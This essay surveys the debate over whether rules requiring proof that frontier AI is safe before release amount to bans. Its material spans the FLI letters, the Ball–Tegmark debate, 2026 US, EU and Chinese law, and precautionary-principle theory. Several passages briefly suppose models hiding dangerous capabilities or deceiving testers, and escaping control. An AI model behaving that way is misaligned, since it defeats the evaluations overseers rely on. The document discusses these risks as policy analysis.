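# Are AI safety-proof requirements bans in disguise?

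## What a safety-proof requirement is and why some call it a ban

An affirmative safety requirement is a rule that forbids a company from building or releasing an AI system until the company has shown that the risks are acceptably low. Supporters mostly have in mind frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and superintelligence, which is AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban charge is the critics' reply that nobody knows how to show that the risks of such systems are acceptably low, so the rule amounts to a prohibition.

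Critics who call a safety-proof requirement a ban are describing what lawyers call a de facto ban, a rule that allows an activity on paper while nobody gets permission, or ever could. A rule can become a de facto ban through its wording, if it demands evidence that does not exist, or through its application, if officials never grant approval. Some critics also allege pretext, meaning that the stated reason for the rule is not the real one. That claim needs separate evidence, because a legislature can shut down an industry without intending to, and someone who wants AI halted can still draft a rule that companies can satisfy.

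### Four choices inside the rule

"Prove that it is safe" leaves a lot open. Anyone drafting the rule has to settle:

- the burden of proof: who must produce the evidence, and who loses if it is missing;
- the standard of proof: how convincing the evidence must be, from "more likely than not" up to "beyond a reasonable doubt";
- the risk threshold: the level of risk that the rule treats as acceptable, such as the one chance in 100,000 that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, give as an illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons;
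- the stage at which proof is due: before training, before the company's own staff use the model, or before release.

A hypothetical model called Tern shows how much each matters. The regulator worries about one kind of accident, in which Tern breaks into a computer system without permission. After training, the developer tests Tern on 10,000 tasks in a sealed laboratory. Staff then give it another 20,000 tasks inside the company, under close watch. No accident happens in any of the 30,000 tasks.

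To estimate how much that proves, suppose that every possible accident rate was equally likely before the tests. After *n* clean tasks, the probability that the true rate is below a threshold *t* is 1 − (1 − *t*)^(*n*+1), or roughly 1 − e^(−*nt*). The starting rule requires the developer to show before release, with 95% confidence, that Tern has an accident in fewer than 1 task in 10,000. With 30,000 clean tasks, the formula gives 95.02%, so Tern barely passes. Each later row of the table changes only one part of this rule.

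| The rule | What the evidence supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 95% that the rate is below the limit | Released |
| Standard raised to 99% | 95% that the rate is below the limit | Blocked |
| Threshold lowered to 1 in 100,000 | 26% that the rate is below the limit | Blocked |
| Proof due before internal use | 63% that the rate is below the limit | Blocked |
| Proof due before training | 0.01% that the rate is below the limit | Blocked |
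| Regulator must prove the rate is above the limit | 5% that the rate is above the limit | Released |

The developer can overcome some of these obstacles by paying for more testing. It needs about 46,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000 to reach 99% confidence, and about 300,000 to meet the lower threshold at 95%. (Courts put no number on "beyond a reasonable doubt"; 99% is one reading of it.) But if the rule requires proof before training, there are no tasks to count because Tern does not exist yet. The developer can get that evidence only by training Tern, which the rule forbids without proof. It would have to argue from smaller models or from theory. If a regulator refused to accept either, that rule would be a ban.

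The burden of proof matters most when the standard is high. In the earlier example, the evidence gives a 26% chance that Tern is below the threshold of 1 in 100,000 and a 74% chance that it is above. Neither side can prove its case at a standard of 95%, so whichever side carries the burden loses. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the burden would rarely decide the outcome, because the evidence nearly always favours one side. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about the wide range of cases where neither side can meet a high standard.

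The calculation favors the developer in one respect, because it assumes that test tasks resemble real use. It also treats the question as one of counting, whereas in practice a developer would more likely submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a public body must judge that case, review required tests and agree before anyone may sell or use the product, the regime is approval regulation. Under an affirmative safety requirement, a legislature could instead let an outside auditor judge the case, or let the developer certify itself and face penalties for a false certificate.

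### What the requirement is not

Under an open prohibition, no number of clean tasks would help Tern's developer win approval, because the lawmaker has already decided. As ExecutiveGov describes it, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 includes a prohibition of this type, a permanent ban on superintelligence. A timed pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish its test results but lets it release the model even if they are bad.

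Under after-the-fact liability, a court takes up the question once somebody has suffered harm. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, point out that this has been the usual approach to digital technology since the 1990s, and that societies have restricted technologies in advance only in exceptional cases, such as nuclear technology and human cloning. They want liability to be the main instrument for AI as well. Tern's developer would then decide alone whether 30,000 clean tasks were enough, and would pay damages if it was wrong.

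The line between these categories isn't always clear. A prohibition that lawmakers promise to lift once certain conditions hold looks a lot like an affirmative safety requirement, but whether it is one depends on whether anyone can bring about those conditions. The two best-known public appeals on the subject are both borderline cases.

### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

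The first appeal came on 22 March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The pause was timed, but the signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, also wanted developers and independent experts to use it to write shared safety protocols that would ensure that any system adhering to them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

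That phrase sets no time limit and borrows the strictest standard of proof that courts use. The letter gives no risk threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether it must be beyond doubt that nothing will go wrong or only that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely. In a footnote, the letter claims "ample legal precedent" and cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". This is a much weaker demand, because a risk can be reasonable and still leave plenty of doubt, as with driving a car. Elsewhere the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required when the possible effects are larger. That would require proof before a system is built, and of its benefits as well as its safety.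 The signatories also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", much as critics object to leaving them to unelected experts.

The second appeal, also from the Future of Life Institute, goes further. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

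The unusual mix of signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent AI researchers; the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti; and five Nobel laureates. The institute counts 134,015 signatories in all on its page of open letters.

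The people behind the statement disagreed about whether it was a ban. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now dated 2026 on the institute's site), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it". On the same page, Russell says, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He describes it as simply a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), read the text as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under conditions anything like today's.

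Judged by the four choices, Russell's description fits the Statement only in part. The first condition works like a very demanding standard of proof, though the text names no threshold and no body that would declare a consensus reached. The second condition has nothing to do with evidence of safety. A developer could prove to every scientist that its system is harmless and still face the prohibition because the public did not want it. On this point the Statement requires more than an affirmative safety requirement would, and its text supports critics who call it a ban.

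The institute's poll also blurs this distinction. Its headline figure was that 64% of US adults think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this figure down into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Only the second group holds the position Russell describes.

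### What the law required in late 2026

No federal law in the United States required a developer to prove anything before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. If officials had access to Tern for 30 days and found it alarming, the order would not stop its release.

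The White House had finalised the framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It did not publish the framework, and in September a group of advocates urged Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A president would probably need Congress to make vetting compulsory. In May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to do so in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (2026).

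On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, which is different from judging whether the model is safe enough to release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

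State laws imposed other duties on developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) refers to state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, some of which Anthropic's draft federal bill would override. An outside evaluation creates a record, but the developer can still release the model after a bad result unless the statute attaches a consequence to it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed came closer to setting a condition on release.

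The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers still do not need the Commission's permission first, so it has to intervene to stop a model. The Act does require proof in advance for "high-risk" uses such as employment or critical infrastructure, through a conformity assessment that Kretschmer and colleagues describe from the draft still under negotiation in 2023. Those duties had not yet taken effect in late 2026, and they depend on how a model is used rather than how powerful it is.

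China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closest in form to a safety-proof requirement. They make providers of public services that could sway opinion carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Much of that assessment concerns the content of a model's answers. So in late 2026, no American, European or Chinese rule required a developer to show, before releasing a frontier model, that the risk of catastrophe was below a set limit, and no other country appears to have gone further.

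Several American proposals would change this, and they differ on who bears the burden of proof. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is the closest to approval regulation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. This would prevent one kind of de facto ban, in which officials block a model by delaying its review.

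Other drafts put the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft is narrower, requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators had their own version, with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. None of these had become law by 1 December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)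 reported that Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act for a Congress that her party would control from January.

### Three positions

Critics hold that an affirmative safety requirement for frontier AI is effectively a ban. Many start from permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new technology without prior approval and deal with harms as they appear. Defenders see the requirement as an ordinary demand that other dangerous industries already face, and they rely on some form of the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. A third camp thinks a halt is justified and is willing to call it that. The camps disagree about whether any developer could supply the proof today or soon, and how much the answer depends on a law's wording or on the officials who apply it.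 They also disagree about how to weigh the benefits lost in a halt against an irreversible harm, whether the largest companies would gain from the rule, who should write the standards and judge the evidence, and whether the people asking for proof would ever accept it.

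## The critics' case that no developer can supply the proof

Set out in full, the ban charge has three premises:

1. The rule forbids developers to build or release a system without proof that it is safe.
2. Nobody can supply that proof.
3. A rule whose condition nobody can meet forbids the activity.

If all three are true, the rule is a de facto ban. Critics seldom state the whole argument, and they emphasize different parts of it.

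Premise 1 is about what the rule says, and that wording sometimes comes from an official. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). (The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.) The White House soon softened this position, and the vetting Trump ordered in June was voluntary. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objected to Hassett's wording, arguing that "proven safe" sounds comforting until someone asks what safety means, who defines it and how long the proof takes.

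Some opponents object to such rules without relying on premise 2. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, expects federal reviewers to be slow, citing the five to nine years that safety reviews of new aircraft take, and expects politics to influence their decisions. Companies could still get approval even if both happened, so this is an argument that the rule would be burdensome, not that it would be a ban.

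The critics who defend premise 2 mean several things by "cannot". Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, criticized California's SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). He argued that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. He also defended premise 3, arguing that if the law makes creators liable anyway, such tools cannot in practice be created "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". This exception weakens the charge, because if big businesses can comply, premise 2 is false for them and the rule is a barrier to small developers rather than a ban.

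A more recent version of the critics' case concerns officials who won't say what they want. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, describes how the government used export controls to keep foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable, and how Anthropic shut the model down because it couldn't enforce the restriction. He complains that "no one knows what would make" Fable and a delayed OpenAI model "safe enough to release", and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". But Fable returned within weeks, with tighter guardrails, after private talks, even though nobody had published the conditions. Londoño has a good argument for publishing a standard, but the episode doesn't show that no developer could meet one.

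An opinion article in Fortune (2026) disputes the more basic assumption that anyone can determine a system's risk in advance, from its capabilities and tests, without observing how it behaves. It points out that everyone is capable of crime, yet we don't imprison everyone as a precaution. If the article is right, a developer can get the crucial evidence only by using the system. But a developer can observe a good deal before the public gets access, as Tern's developer did during internal use. The objection is strongest for harms that appear only once millions of people use a model in ways its developer never tried.

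### A dilemma from 2023

The sharpest statement of the charge that these requirements are bans is in the comments on *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Akash Wasil, who was later first author on *Affirmative safety*, published the post on 25 April 2023. He argued against letting a company deploy a model as long as outside testers found nothing wrong with it.

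Wasil wanted the company to produce evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it. He gave three reasons. The possible harm was far larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Tests might miss dangerous capabilities, particularly if a model had reasons to hide them. And companies had more money, expertise and access than any auditor. In a footnote, he conceded that nobody yet knew concretely what evidence would show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model was safe. He suggested that one criterion might be that researchers understood nearly all of a model's decision-making. He favored erring on the side of caution until companies could develop such tests.

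A commenter told Wasil that if he wanted AI development banned, he should say so. Wasil asked what his proposal had to do with a ban, since the two seemed quite different to him. The commenter replied that, as far as they could tell, nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule enforced as written would stop all AI development. If officials enforced it more loosely, it might have little to do with safety. For example, developers might have to send some bureau a six-thousand-page "proof", which would leave AI to large companies with compliance departments. Or they might have to prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. The commenter asked whether any existing system could pass Wasil's test, and the thread ends without an answer.

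The claim about literal enforcement rests on the gap Wasil admitted in his footnote. The claim about loose enforcement has support from people who share Wasil's aims. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would by default just lead them to write bad ones.

Still, the dilemma fails if there is a test between the two extremes that an acceptably safe system can pass and a dangerous one would probably fail. Tern's starting rule was such a test for one kind of accident, provided that the test tasks resembled real use. The commenter left room for this, saying that the policy would make sense if people clearly understood which types of model were safe. Whether the dilemma holds therefore depends on what developers can show about their models now, which may differ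 from model to model. A developer whose model fails at the first steps of a cyberattack has a fairly easy case to make. If the model can carry out the whole attack, the developer has to show that it won't, or that nobody can make it do so.

Another participant in the thread argued that, even with a well-designed test, checking whether a capable model is deceiving its testers may be harder than training one that doesn't deceive them. A company could then have a safe system and no way to show it. Wasil answered that regulators should be flexible and also accept evidence about how the company trained the model. That would help only if the company could explain why its training method prevents deception.

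### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, developed premise 2 in a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Liron Shapira hosted the debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, and released it on his podcast Doom Debates on 21 November 2025. The debate was about the Statement on Superintelligence, but Tegmark mostly defended something closer to approval regulation, an "FDA for AI".

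Ball's first objection was that other regulators don't ask companies to prove a negative. Manufacturers don't have to prove to the Federal Aviation Administration that a plane won't crash. They make positive statements about components, such as that a turbine's chemistry conforms to a technical standard, and regulators also look at how the company manages risk. Tegmark agreed with the description but said the government ultimately wants to know something simpler, such as how many hours a plane flies on average before a failure.

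Tegmark has the stronger argument about negative claims, since engineers use numbers to support ones such as "fails less than once in so many hours." But Ball's example points to a harder problem. Regulators can learn something about crashes from standards for turbine blades because engineers know how a cracked blade can bring down a plane. Nobody has a comparable account of how the parts of a large AI model produce its behaviour. Counting failures can partly make up for that when failures are frequent and survivable, but nobody can count repeated losses of control over a superintelligence.

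The second objection was that a frontier model, unlike a drug certified for a disease, has no bounded list of uses. Ball asked what the positive statements about its safety would be. He expected a regulator with such a broad subject to acquire equally broad powers. Voters and threatened industries would press it to add conditions such as "the model cannot result in job loss", which no developer of a useful general system could promise.

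Tegmark's answer was to list unacceptable harms instead of uses. A company would have to show, for instance, that its model won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons or cause the overthrow of the US government. Ball nearly accepted this in principle. He said "okay, fine" if someone could formulate such a statement about existential risk, but he doubted that politics would keep the list so short.

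With a short list of harms, a developer has a clearer target but still has to rule out those harms across every use. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan described a related difficulty in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The risks of an AI system come increasingly from the software and hardware that people connect to a model and the computing power they use to run it. A certificate for the model alone may therefore be weak evidence about the system that people later build around it. A safety case addresses this problem by covering only a stated use, which works for a company that controls access to its model. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download and modify, it can't hold users to that use.

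Ball's third objection was that a statute banning superintelligence would have to define it, and the definition would also cover systems we want. He described an AI that speeds up AI research, has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He thought lawmakers would in practice allow GPT-6 and decide that GPT-7 was too frightening.

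Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could apply to any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm" and state what the company must demonstrate. But a developer would still need to know whether its system is covered. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* similarly argues that a ban on whatever could lead to human extinction needs clear thresholds for the steps that come first, because a law has to act before the harm. SB 1047 had such a threshold, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives as more than 10^26 computing operations in training, or similar performance on common benchmarks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such thresholds may quickly go out of date.

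But an overly broad definition does much less damage under an affirmative safety requirement than under an open prohibition. A prohibition would permanently block Ball's mathematician. Under a requirement, its developer could release it after paying for tests and waiting, unless premise 2 is true even of harmless systems. The third objection is therefore stronger against the Statement than against the FDA-style rule that Tegmark was defending by then.

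Ball's last point was that researchers can't learn whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. A ban would either stop that work or reserve it for a specially sanctioned group, which he feared would become a monopoly. Tern's developer faced the same problem when proof was due before training. A rule that applies only at release avoids this problem, and in the debate Tegmark often spoke of what companies must show before they sell or launch a system. The Statement, however, prohibits development. In his closing remarks, Ball noted that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement's text.

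### Why a plain "never" bothered Ball less

When the Statement came out, a month before the debate, Ball surprised its supporters by writing, in an exchange quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that he would have stayed silent if the text had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was concerned about "the 'until proven safe' issue" because he didn't see how existing research could proceed in practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Statement, had assumed the condition was meant as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz thought so too, and suspected that Ball was wrong about how Ball himself would have reacted to a plain "never".

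Ball's stated reason doesn't fully explain the preference, since a permanent ban would also stop the research. The debate suggests that people can sign "never" to express their values without anyone expecting a law, while "until proven safe" sounds like a policy, which needs someone to do the dangerous research and someone to judge the results. Ball objected to the institutions he thought would fill those roles. He told Tegmark that, depending on the specifics, he would have been open to a statement about guarantees that laboratories should make regarding "empirical evaluations about their models". *Kicking the Tires*, which he wrote with Kevin Frazier, proposes voluntary testing before release (Ball and Frazier, 2026). So he accepts testing, and even some guarantees, but doesn't want a standing prohibition that only a successful proof can lift.

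"Until proven safe" is also Ball's paraphrase. The Statement asks for scientific consensus, which scientists can reach about something they haven't strictly proven.

### Two meanings of "proof"

The paraphrase matters because the argument that proof requirements are bans is valid only if "proof" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If it means certainty, premise 2 is true, since nobody can be certain that a powerful system will never do harm, but premise 1 is false of most serious proposals. Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence that risks stay below a threshold, and even Hassett compared his rule to drug approval, where regulators routinely approve medicines with known side effects. Mowshowitz, who supports the Statement, doesn't think anyone can "prove" that a superintelligence is safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, because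 not building it has large downsides too.

If "proof" instead means adequate evidence, premise 1 describes the proposals fairly, but the impossibility of proving a negative no longer supports premise 2. Critics would have to show that developers can't produce adequate evidence either, which is a claim about the current state of research. The LessWrong commenter and the Fortune article give reasons to believe that claim. Howard's 2024 argument mostly doesn't, because it concerns whether a creator can ensure that a model is *never* used for harm.

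Defenders can't settle the matter by asking for "adequate" rather than "certain" proof, because people disagree enormously about what would be adequate. In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without anything like an FDA for AI. Suppose each started from his own figure in judging the same very powerful system, and could approve it only if the risk was at most 0.01%. Ball could approve it before seeing any tests. Tegmark would need evidence about 90,000 times more likely to turn up if the system was safe than if it was dangerous. The same safety case could easily satisfy Ball and fall far short for Tegmark, so whether premise 2 is true depends partly on who judges the evidence.

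Companies' views offer a little evidence against premise 2. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that sells models presumably wouldn't ask for a rule it thought it couldn't meet. But the draft bill that Anthropic proposed puts the burden of proof on the government, so we can't infer from Amodei's support that he thinks Anthropic could carry that burden.

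### A ban or a delay of unknown length

If critics are right that no developer of the most powerful systems can supply adequate evidence today, then by premise 3 the rule forbids those systems for now, and defenders should admit it. Wasil more or less did when he said that we should err on the side of caution until better tests exist. That doesn't mean the rule forbids them forever or is wrong. If the evidence it requires is reasonable, a developer's failure to produce it may be a good reason to stop.

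How long the prohibition lasts depends heavily on whether the rule leaves safety research legal. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a method that regulators would accept, which makes the average wait ten years. If the rule also stops them from building the systems they need to study, and the chance falls to 1% a year, the average wait is a hundred years. Both rules might contain the words "until proven safe", but the second would be a ban rather than a long delay for nearly everyone now working in the field. These probabilities are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so companies and investors might treat even the first rule as a ban.

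Tegmark expects a requirement to raise the yearly chance. He guessed that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials and safety, and argued that AI companies would spend much more if approval depended on it. More spending would plausibly buy some of the evidence, such as more test tasks for Tern, but it's less clear that it would quickly produce the missing theory of how models work. Redwood Research predicts that companies would instead put the effort into weak safety cases.

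A much shorter delay can still amount to a ban on a particular product. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. The comparison is unfair to the FDA, since the drug figure includes discovery and trials as well as the agency's review. But if review took two years, a model with a useful life of 15 months would be obsolete before anyone could buy it, so its developer would have little reason to build it.

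Mowshowitz says the Statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so he thinks a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in that time. Ball doesn't fit that description very well. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was upwards of 80%, and that general superintelligence could arrive in five to ten. On that forecast, researchers have perhaps five years to develop an acceptable method of proof before the rule starts to block anything. They can use those years only if the rule lets them build and study increasingly powerful systems.

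## Permissionless innovation and the benefits a halt would forgo

Critics of affirmative safety requirements often draw on the idea that people learn how to make a technology safe mainly by using it, which is much older than the AI debate. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended this idea in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, argued that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of "No trials without guarantees against error". He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

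He reasoned that first models are rarely reliable and engineers find their faults by running them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical accident after another. This leaves society with fewer resources to deal with accidents nobody foresaw.

Wildavsky called preventing harms in advance "anticipation" and recovering from them afterwards "resilience". He argues in *Anticipation Versus Resilience* that resilience is the worse strategy only if people know what will go wrong, when, and how to stop it, and then actually stop it. Nobody knows all that about frontier AI, so his argument seems to favor the critics.

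But he didn't want to rely on resilience alone. He wrote in the 1979 letter that he would still guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a varied supply can survive the failure of one source. If most of the economy came to depend on two or three AI models, his argument would support some limits on them. Resilience also requires enough people to survive the error and learn from it.

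He also criticized regulators who finish a risk assessment and then say "Let's be conservative". The assessment already weighs each outcome by its severity, so the extra caution counts severity twice. An AI regulator would make this mistake by setting a tiny risk threshold because a catastrophe would be so severe, and then inflating the estimated probability for the same reason.

### Weak and strong precaution

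The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), which applies only to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Weak versions, which he calls unobjectionable, hold that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. An example is the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which applies this only to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

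Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, the government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, adds that whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. Sunstein thought this seemed to impose "a burden of proof that cannot be met", which is close to calling the requirement a ban. But he mainly argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

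Sunstein used arsenic in drinking water as an example. In the worst case, the old American limit might have caused over 100 deaths a year, so the strong precautionary principle required a stricter one. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cited a low-end estimate of one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean up to 30 deaths a year, so the principle also forbade the stricter limit. He didn't endorse the estimate, and researchers dispute it, but his argument required only that the deaths be possible, because the strong principle applies to any possible risk.

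In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) explains why people still think the principle gives clear advice. For instance, they notice losses more than missed gains, and they focus on one danger while ignoring the side effects of the remedy.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that strong precaution creates a presumption in favor of regulation, which a company can overcome with evidence and without showing zero risk. A law could let the company do so by proving that its product's benefits exceed its costs. Sachs points out that American drug approval already puts the burden of proof on the company. He concedes that nobody should apply the principle dogmatically to every risk.

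Sachs has the stronger argument about a single statute. Sunstein's paralysis argument defeats strong precaution as a universal rule for making decisions. It doesn't defeat a law that requires proof of safety for frontier models, because the legislature has already chosen which risk to address and everyone knows what the law forbids. But because of Sunstein's argument, the law's supporters can't justify it just by saying "better safe than sorry". They have to compare the risks of releasing the models with the risks of going without them.

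Wildavsky's argument defeats any version that requires a guarantee or stops the trials people would learn from. It is much weaker against a rule that allows laboratory trials and asks for evidence before release. Neither man's argument applies to the weak versions, but an affirmative safety requirement is not one of them, because it shifts the burden of proof.

Winter and Bullock apply a similar distinction to AI in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They say a "hard" principle, which forbids any possibly dangerous action until someone proves it safe, would for the foreseeable future prohibit transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They are less critical of the European Union's version, in which officials weigh the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate.

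### The default for AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, did the most to turn these objections into a program. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, he argues that innovation should continue unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, whereas an affirmative safety requirement puts it on the developer.

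Thierer applied permissionless innovation to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He wrote that developers constantly adjust their algorithms, so most failures are mundane and hard to foresee, and some are revealed only by experience. A rule written in advance may therefore restrict harmless systems and still miss the real problem. He preferred courts, product recalls, consumer protection law and voluntary standards.

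Thierer made an exception for the worst dangers. Extreme precautionary controls are justified, he wrote, when the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons already qualified. How far the exception extends depends on how the "or" is read. If one item on the list is enough, his test would allow strict controls on a model with a small chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If the harm must also be highly probable, hardly any frontier model would qualify. He did say that critics must prove their case with a proper risk analysis, so he probably wouldn't accept a merely conceivable catastrophe.

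He has been clearer about licensing. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he warned that catching developers who trained frontier systems without permission would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules.

After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* called the idea "a bureaucratic instantiation of the precautionary principle". It argued that an agency could hardly judge a project's safety before work began, since even ChatGPT's creators had not expected some of its capabilities, and that investors would hesitate to back a company that might never get its license. Both points apply mainly to proof required before training, and are weaker if the developer can build and test the model first. The essay also argued that any existential threat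 was too distant for regulators to understand, a claim that is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023.

Dean Ball described a more gradual alternative in his debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira hosted. People build a technology and spread it through the economy. If it causes harm, the victims sue. Experience and court decisions produce standards that many companies accept, and governments eventually write these into law. Ball expected this process to take a decade or more for AI. He thought that if officials wrote standards without that experience, the standards would be unrealistic and burdensome.

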